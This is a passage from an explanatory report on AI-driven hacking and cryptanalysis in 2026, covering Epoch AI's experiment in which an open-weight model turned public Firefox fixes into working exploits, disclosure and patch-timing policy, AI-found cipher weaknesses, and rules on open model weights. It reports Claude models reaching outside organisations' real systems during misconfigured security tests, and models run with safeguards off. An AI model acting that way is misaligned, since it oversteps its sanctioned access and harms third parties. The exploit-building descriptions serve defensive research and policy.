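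Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would accelerate existing trends rather than create a sudden new level of danger. One warning he had in mind came from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states.

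Five or six weeks without a disaster is good evidence against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let ordinary criminals shut down hospitals or power grids at will, people would have noticed. But the lack of a disaster is much weaker evidence about smaller harms. Suppose a country normally has 50 serious attacks a month, give or take about seven by chance. If the model caused ten more, the total of 60 could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Victims may also take weeks to discover an intrusion, and some never report it.

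Within a few weeks of Lambert's post, many serious software flaws became public, and people began to call the wave "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and work on code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers apparently stole billions of dollars.

When a flaw is published, a fix is often on the way, so a wave of disclosures may be a sign that defenders are using better tools. It is a sign of harm if attackers found the flaws first or used them before people installed the fix. The Binance theft was an actual loss, but Lambert noted that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so another one is weak evidence about AI's effect.

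On 30 October, Lambert said he still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He thought the trouble so far had mostly affected companies that run large digital services, and he distinguished between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure failing.

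He offered one reason why better exploits might not quickly lead to more damage. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to find an attack on Firefox, but finding the exploit is only one step, and a criminal would still have had to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. This is a fair point about a single exploit, but it answers Saxe's concern less well because he expects criminals to use AI agents for the other steps too.

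The break-ins that investigators have clearly traced to AI models mostly involve closed ones. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had misconfigured the environment, which left Claude online. All of these models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking. People have also misused closed models deliberately. Saxe points to Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude in their attacks.

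No comparable public record links a serious attack to GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model, but this is partly because of who keeps records. After finding its first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Nobody can do this for copies of GLM-5.3 on private computers. A victim may find the attacker's program without any sign of which model helped write it, and an attacker who runs the model privately has no account for a company to investigate.

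The lack of attacks attributed to open models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for closed models. It is still some evidence, because careless attackers leave traces and police sometimes seize their computers. Counts of attacks before and after the release would be better evidence if they covered enough months to distinguish a lasting rise from ordinary variation. But closed models also improved over the same months, so GLM-5.3's effect would still be hard to isolate.

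## Firefox, autumn 2026: published security fixes turned into attacks

Records of real attacks may take a long time to show what difference GLM-5.3 made. Experiments are quicker, and Epoch AI published one at the end of October. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had already put in its public code, and turned them into attacks on every version of Firefox that was current during a period of nearly six weeks.

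### How a fix points to the flaw

Firefox has the same kind of patch gap as the invented picload library. A fix usually enters the public code before users receive it in a release, and in the meantime an attacker can study the change to find the flaw.

Mozilla tries to make security fixes hard to notice by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also restricts the related bug reports until most users have updated, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). An attacker therefore had to pick the security fixes out of many harmless changes before starting the slow work of building an exploit.

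That work used to take experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The patch gap did little harm if the update arrived before attackers could build an exploit.

In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much faster AI could turn published fixes into attacks. They gave Claude models 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had typically published the code for these fixes 19 days before releasing them to users. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. But the researchers ran this part of Firefox without the rest of the browser's protections, and few people had access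 to the model.

### Epoch AI's experiment

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a harder test with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Epoch AI wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. They presented the task as a security exercise and told the model to look for fixes that the released version did not yet contain. The model then worked without help for up to 48 hours, choosing the flaws and the method of attack itself.

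The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October (156.0 to 158.0.1). The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the services Epoch AI used to run the model, including Z.ai's own, blocked the work.

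Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic offline environment for the model. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of another attack once the preparation is done. A criminal would have to pay for some preparation too, though perhaps less, since criminals don't need to keep their experiments offline.

In one attempt, GLM-5.3 noticed an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. It still could not reach the file, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that cannot freely use the rest of the computer. As Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains, a full attack needs one bug to take over this process and another to get out of it. The model studied its crashes, gave up on approaches that failed and added stages until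 the page worked.

To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, but Epoch AI has not established whether they would still work.

Mozilla had been searching Firefox with the best closed models since February, but a cheaper open model found a hidden flaw that they had apparently missed. In that respect the result is more worrying. But the latest attacks all depended on that flaw, so a single fix broke them.

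Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, and they failed. Chrome's code is also largely public, so the failure shows that a visible fix doesn't automatically give an attacker a working exploit. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They mention Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. Anthropic had reported a cheap attack on Chrome, but that may have been a much easier task than stealing a file from the complete browser.

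Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. This is reasonable, because they measured what an attacker could do, not how much the same model could help defenders. Their own work led to a fix for Firefox's 200 million users.

### A capability that makes disclosure riskier

Once a capability is widely available, it changes which vulnerability disclosures are safe. A fix that Mozilla published in 2025 was useless to most criminals, because they could not have worked out the flaw and built an exploit before users received the update. The same fix, published the same way in October 2026, could help anyone able to run GLM-5.3. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the model puts many more people in the Goldilocks zone.

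If each version left something to exploit, a new attack for every weekly update would cost about $52,000 a year at $1,000 each, which many ransomware gangs could afford. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the company had earlier aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use published fixes to exploit some flaws that more powerful models discovered, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. A laboratory that tests an open model only on finding flaws unaided will therefore underestimate what people can do with it.

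This complicates the case for giving defenders the best models first. Since February, Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159 alone contained 167. Each fix removes a flaw permanently, but until users install it, attackers can use it to find the flaw. Mozilla still had good reason to look for the flaws, because attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 would have found some of them without seeing the fixes. But early access does less good if the fixes sit in public code for weeks before users install them.

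Open weights are only one reason the gap has become more dangerous. In Anthropic's June test, Claude Opus 4.8, which is sold to the public, built two exploits with its safeguards off. Someone might have done the same by getting past those safeguards, a step that open weights make unnecessary.

### Monthly and weekly updates

Before Epoch AI's experiment, Mozilla had already begun to shorten the gap. It used to release a major version every four weeks and one planned smaller update in between. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced in May that Mozilla would move to weekly updates. On 1 September, Mozilla also began releasing major versions every two weeks. Its *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) gives ordinary reasons for the September change, such as delivering finished work sooner and making releases more predictable.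 Chrome now updates weekly as well.

Suppose a fix enters Firefox's public code on Wednesday 14 October 2026, one day too late for that week's update. Suppose also that an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, and that users install each update three days after its release. The table compares shipping the fix in the next weekly update, on 20 October, with shipping it in a four-weekly update on 10 November.

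| Release practice | Attack ready | Users protected | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks, fix public at once | 16 October | 13 November | 28 |
| Weekly, fix public at once | 16 October | 23 October | 7 |
| Weekly, fix private until release | 22 October | 23 October | 1 |

Four-weekly updates would have been just fast enough against an exploit that took 30 days to build, because it would have been ready on 13 November, the day those updates protected users. Against an exploit built in two days, weekly updates cut the time users are exposed by three quarters, but a week remains.

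The remaining delay is hard to remove. A browser update needs several days of testing, because a faulty one can break websites or crash the browser for millions of people. Some users also go days without restarting the browser to install an update. Mozilla has paid staff and an automatic update system, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may be unable to test and release a new version every week. Each product that includes the library would then have to send out its own update.

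### Keeping the fix private until it ships

In the example, hiding the fix until release would shorten the exposure more than releasing more often, cutting it to one day even under the four-weekly schedule. But the flaw would then stay open three weeks longer than under the weekly schedule, and somebody else might find it without seeing the fix. Private fixes therefore work best with frequent releases.

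Antipov reports that Mozilla again keeps regression tests private until the fix ships. These tests check that an old bug has not come back, and can reveal exactly how to trigger it. Hiding only the tests may not help much, because Xiao and colleagues had removed them from the material they gave Claude, and Mythos Preview still built its eight exploits. Epoch AI recommends keeping the fix itself private too, until it is ready to ship.

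For an open-source project, this means giving up some of the benefits of working in public. Outside programmers can't review a fix they can't see, and volunteers who test early versions can't report that it breaks something. Other projects that reuse the code have to wait for the release or join a trusted group that gets the fix early. Somebody has to choose the members of that group, which is the same difficulty Anthropic had in choosing defenders for Project Glasswing.

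Even a trusted group may leak enough information to help attackers. Coordinated disclosure often involves warning several projects that a fix is coming, and a vague warning used to be fairly safe. But a developer quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) found that his AI agents could discover a flaw before a public patch existed, even when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. He concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they respond to security problems. KIberblick mentions an August case in which somebody scanned a security fix ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed it.

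Still, hiding a fix for a few days reduces openness only slightly, because everyone can inspect and criticise the change once the update is out. A project that responded by closing its code permanently would do much more harm.

### Fixing linked flaws at different times

Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times, so that their dangerous periods do not overlap. A full attack needs several flaws. If Mozilla fixes the part that displays web pages and the sandbox at the same time, an attacker may learn both required steps from the published fixes. Mozilla has not said when it will start separating them.

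In a hypothetical case, Mozilla finds a page-display flaw and a sandbox flaw on the same day. It publishes the first fix on 1 December and waits to publish the second until 11 December, when nearly all users have installed the first. An attacker who reads the second fix then knows how to escape from the sandbox, but can no longer use the page-display flaw to get into it on most computers. However, the delay leaves the sandbox flaw open for at least ten extra days, which helps criminals if they already know about it.

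Epoch AI's results cast doubt on this plan because, in the attacks on the latest versions, GLM-5.3 found one of the necessary flaws itself. Spacing out the public fixes would not have kept it from assembling a complete attack. The plan depends on Mozilla using stronger models to find such hidden flaws first. That is more plausible now that Firefox 159 has fixed the flaw GLM-5.3 kept finding, but nobody knows how many others remain.

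The plan also requires a project's developers to know which of its flaws an attacker could combine. Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley says it will mean coordinating several development processes, and that the company does not want to slow down repairs. The maintainers of a small library have less control, because an attacker may combine its flaw with one in somebody else's program. They may not know that the other flaw exists, let alone when that program's developers will publish a fix.

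### Whether closed code still protects

When a company keeps its code private, outsiders can't read a fix before it ships. Afterwards they can compare the old and new versions of the compiled program, the form that computers run, but this is much harder than reading source code because compiling removes most of the names and structure that help people understand it.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. They gave Claude models the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's short public notices and the output of standard tools that partly reconstruct the code. Mythos Preview found a way to crash Windows with 18 of the flaws. It turned eight of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other Claude model completed one, though Opus 4.8 came close.

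So closed code still stopped weaker models in June, but not the strongest one. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on compiled programs, though they expect the threat to grow. GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's other exploit tests, which suggests the protection from closed code may not last long.

An attacker can't study a fix to closed code until the update is out, which remains an advantage even against a model that reads compiled programs well. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit 18 days before the repaired version was released. But Mythos Preview also built its eight attacks faster than Microsoft's automatic service for organisations rolls out a Windows update. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

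Browsers and office computers are relatively easy to update. Epoch AI's researchers worry more about routers and phones, which often wait weeks or months for a fix. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and factory equipment, which may accept updates only during planned maintenance. For these systems, they suggest reducing the number of exploitable flaws. Developers can rewrite critical parts in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory bugs, or add protections that block a whole type of attack. But rewriting old software takes years, and it won't help a router that its maker no longer supports.

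## Cryptography, 2026: when a new algorithm is itself the vulnerability

The flaws in the Firefox experiments were mistakes in one program, and Mozilla could correct them. An attack on a cipher can succeed even when every program works as its developers intended. The attack is an algorithm that others can reuse once someone describes it, and also a vulnerability in every product that relies on the cipher. Advice to publish algorithms freely but disclose vulnerabilities carefully is therefore contradictory for a paper that describes such an attack.

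### How a better algorithm weakens a cipher

When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on public-key cryptography. The bank keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse should take too long to be practical. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that this protection depends on shaky mathematical assumptions. Nobody has proved that the reverse calculation has to be slow, and cryptographers trust that it is because many people have looked for a fast method and failed.

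RSA, one of the most common schemes, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. For a small number like 10,403, trying the primes in order from 2 finds the factor 101 on the 26th try. A faster method is to look for a square that exceeds 10,403 by another square. The first candidate, 102², is 10,404, which is larger by 1², so 10,403 is (102 − 1) × (102 + 1), or 101 × 103. This method is so fast only when the two primes are close together, which RSA software avoids. A fast general method would weaken every RSA key at once.

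Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. A strength of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each bit lost halves the work. Cryptographers may call a scheme "broken" while it is still safe to use. If a new attack reduced the strength from 128 bits to 100, it would be about 270 million times faster than the previous best attack, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it.

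### Why replacement takes years

Sometimes a longer key restores the lost strength. Otherwise people have to switch to another scheme, and both ends of every connection must support it. A browser maker can add the new scheme in an update, but bank cards, cars and factory machines may have the old one built into their chips. Many organisations don't know everywhere they use the old scheme.

SHA-1, once the standard algorithm for computing cryptographic hashes, shows how long it can take to retire a broken algorithm. In 2005, a team led by Wang Xiaoyun of Shandong University in China published an attack on it that was faster than brute force. Major browsers stopped accepting website certificates based on SHA-1 in 2017, the year researchers first carried out such an attack in full. In 2022, the US standards agency NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

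Encryption has a further problem that software patches don't. In its warning of 2 December, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A new scheme can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Suppose information must stay secret for S years, replacing the scheme takes M years, and an adversary will have a working attack in A years. Some of the information is at risk if

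S + M > A

A hospital that must keep records secret for ten years and needs five to replace its encryption is safe only if the attack is at least 15 years away. If publication brings the attack forward to eight years from now, even the records it sends today are at risk. Signatures are easier to deal with because a forged one is useless once devices stop accepting the old keys.

One remedy is to build systems that let operators replace a cryptographic scheme without rebuilding everything. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA recommended this ahead of a 1 January deadline for national security systems.

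### The dispute over cryptography papers, 1977 to 1989

The NSA, which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, had long done almost all the work on cryptography when academics took it up in the 1970s. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society IEEE to warn that researchers who presented cryptography papers at an upcoming conference might be breaking the export rules for weapons. The agency said he had acted on his own. At the conference, Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented two students' papers himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. The next year the government put secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications for encryption devices, but withdrew the orders within months after protests.

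The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal authority to review papers before publication. He got a voluntary system, which a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981. Authors could send their papers to the agency, which could ask for changes, but they were free to refuse. George Davida, whose patent application had received one of the secrecy orders, sat on the group and opposed even voluntary review.

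The system faded during the 1980s. In 1989 the NSA tried to stop Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, from publishing new ciphers he had designed at Xerox. A copy of his paper reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. By then cryptographers were holding open conferences every year in America and Europe, and the agency had no authority over the foreign ones. NIST later began choosing civilian ciphers through public competitions, in which anyone may try to break the candidates.

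This precedent fits 2026 only partly, because many of the disputed papers described stronger ciphers, which protected their users and made the NSA's spying harder. A closer parallel is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack that IBM researchers knew by 1974. They made the cipher they were designing resistant to it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. It stayed secret for about 16 years, until two Israeli researchers published it in 1990, but in the meantime other designers had built ciphers that it broke easily.

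### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for digital signature schemes, which let a computer check who sent a message or a piece of software. In 2022 NIST had asked for additional schemes that would withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main public-key methods. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

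On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a better attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the public since April, found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker sees a disguised description of a lattice and has to work out how it relates to a simpler one. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain symmetry, a way to rearrange the lattice so that it looks the same, would help. They had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos Preview found one. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The researcher supervising them was not an expert in lattice cryptography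 and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

Anthropic describes the result as halving HAWK's effective key size. This makes an attack far more than twice as fast, because halving the number of bits reduces the number of steps to its square root. The table is based on a hypothetical computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Case | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, best earlier attack | 2⁶⁴ | 585 years |
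| HAWK-256, new attack | 2³⁸ | Under 5 minutes |
| A scheme with 128 bits of strength | 2¹²⁸ | About 10²² years |
| The same scheme with half the bits | 2⁶⁴ | 585 years |

HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, lost somewhat less than half its bits of security, but the attack still took 67 million times fewer steps. The steps of the real attack are slower than the table assumes. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green says it takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would have restored the lost strength but removed many of HAWK's advantages over its competitors. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement.

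Anthropic told the designers in June and consulted the US government and industry before publishing the full method with working code. The decision was easy because nobody was using HAWK, so criminals had nothing to attack. The world also avoided adopting a signature scheme weaker than its designers believed. Because HAWK was still a candidate, the repair took one day instead of the years needed for a deployed scheme.

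Publication also let other people check the result, since, as Green points out, anyone can run the code and see that it recovers keys. The other main result in July was harder to check. Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form uses only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and even the faster attack is far from practical. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

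Willison (2026) quotes Green as saying that AI could hardly have become good at this at a better time, because the world is already moving to new schemes and can test them before relying on them.

The July release carried some risk. Anthropic and its academic partners also published CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests that measures how well models attack ciphers, and a rival could use it to build a better codebreaking model. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use.

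### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the schemes meant to withstand quantum computers.

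Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

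The government had announced the discoveries three days before. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the NSA and two other US agencies as saying that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Neither the companies nor the government named the affected schemes, so outsiders tried to work out which they were. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove. He concluded that ordinary computers could probably attack 256-bit elliptic curves much faster than experts had thought, and that RSA might be safe for a while. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that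 Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. These accounts agree on elliptic curves, but they are inferences and second-hand information.

The case for withholding the method is strong, because attackers need the details, while most defenders have to move to post-quantum schemes however the attack works. But rival codebreakers can learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find, and Valsorda's analysis suggests where they might look.

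Vagueness also harms defenders. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which the price of Bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Soghoian fears a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Naming the affected schemes without revealing the method would let organisations replace the weakest ones first. It would also help attackers, though less than it would have before outsiders narrowed the list.

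Anthropic chose differently for another discovery on 30 November, when it published a quantum attack on some of the lattice mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Unlike HAWK, those standards are already coming into use. But the attack would require a quantum computer of astronomical size, so publishing it put nobody in immediate danger, and people who have to rely on the standards benefit when outside experts study them. How soon someone could carry out an attack therefore matters, as well as whether anyone uses the scheme.

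### The reported pause

The companies do not mention a pause in research in their statement. The claim that the government asked for one comes from news reports. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story of 3 December that cited people familiar with the matter. According to the Times story, the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop and to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

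VandeHei (2026) also reported a request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but could not establish whether every laboratory had complied. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

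On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing these accounts. Several news organisations report that a request was made, though they rely on unnamed people and may share sources. It is less certain how much research has stopped, and for how long.

The NSA is also considering lasting rules, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work, and the agency might see their findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules could limit customers' use of commercial models to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Such rules would go much further than the voluntary review of 1981, which began only once somebody had written a paper. Clearances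 generally go only to US citizens, so requiring them would exclude many cryptographers. Limits on customers could also stop designers from testing a new scheme as thoroughly as Anthropic tested HAWK.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that defenders may need time before the public learns of a weakness in a deployed system. But she argues that modern cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also thinks nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser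 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement. History supports her point about borders, since researchers in China published the SHA-1 attack and researchers in Israel published differential cryptanalysis. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts also expect research controls to harm national security.

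Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft. Adversaries might need years to find an attack but only days to steal a finished one, so a laboratory that postpones the work leaves them less to steal. But a pause is unlikely to last long enough. In other kinds of hacking, open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If codebreaking ability spreads at a similar pace, a six-month pause would cover only a tenth of a five-year migration. Defenders would also learn less during those months about which schemes to replace first and whether the replacements are sound.

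A pause might still make sense while a laboratory improves its security. But tightening security, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they have done around their most capable models, addresses the risk of theft more directly and lets the research continue.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell, but the agency kept differential cryptanalysis secret for years. If it was already using the new weaknesses to spy, it would have a reason to delay publication other than protecting the public. Soghoian therefore wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss the briefings, and NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

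## Laws and proposals on open release, 2024 to 2026

Governments have mostly not regulated published AI algorithms. Their AI rules cover trained models, and differ mainly in whether a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that sells access to a running model.

### The Commerce Department's advice in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful open-weight models. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report weighed dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and fake sexual images against the benefits of open weights for small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

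NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time" but to monitor the risks and prepare to respond quickly. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict exactly what future models will do.

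NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence, develop thresholds for particular risks and act if a model crossed them. It did not set a level of danger at which the government should restrict weights, so there is no exact test of whether the events of 2026 meet its conditions.

Much of the missing evidence on capability now exists. Government institutes in America and Britain regularly test open models' hacking ability, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. There is still little evidence of harm. In August Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but such agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have used an open model. The evidence is enough to justify reconsidering the 2024 advice, but not enough by itself to justify a ban.

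### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that developers offer in the EU, whether as weights or through a service. It does not cover papers describing an algorithm or models built only for scientific research. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

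A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, is exempt from the first two duties. If the developer is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions exist because an open release already gives outsiders much of the information the documents would contain. But it usually includes little about the training data, so the copyright and data duties remain.

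Many models that people call open do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. According to guidance the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, forbids commercial use or sets special terms for companies with very many users. Meta's Llama licences include special terms for such companies.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or the number of people it reaches. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, though the last duty has little effect once the weights are public. Publishing weights gives people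 more information about a dangerous capability but doesn't make it less dangerous. Compliance may also be harder after an open release, according to the Act's preamble, so developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold.

Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold of 10²⁵. R1 therefore qualified for the exemption unless the Commission designated it. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, a developer could match a model at the threshold a year later with only 10²⁴ operations, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The Commission can adjust the threshold.

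Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and did not change the open-source exemption.

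### The White House exempts American open models

The Trump administration has been friendlier to American open models than to Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open weights, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 to address AI's catastrophic risks, and the vetting framework that followed did not cover these models.

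Under the White House framework, developers voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing before release. Open models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and that exempt models might be reviewed later if their abilities increase sharply.

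The exemption is reasonable as long as American open models are well behind closed ones. But because nobody can recall published weights, a review before release is more useful for open models than for equally capable closed ones.

Outsiders also can't check what counts as a jump in ability, because the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the government previewed the framework to large companies but largely left out open-source developers.

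The review has been less voluntary in practice for closed models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it broadly in July. The security policy now gives developers who want to avoid such delays a reason to publish weights instead.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Under the accord, auditors may examine how Meta, which signed it and publishes weights, makes its decisions. Such commitments do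 not cover people who modify a model after downloading it, or foreign laboratories that did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

### Bills that would require approval

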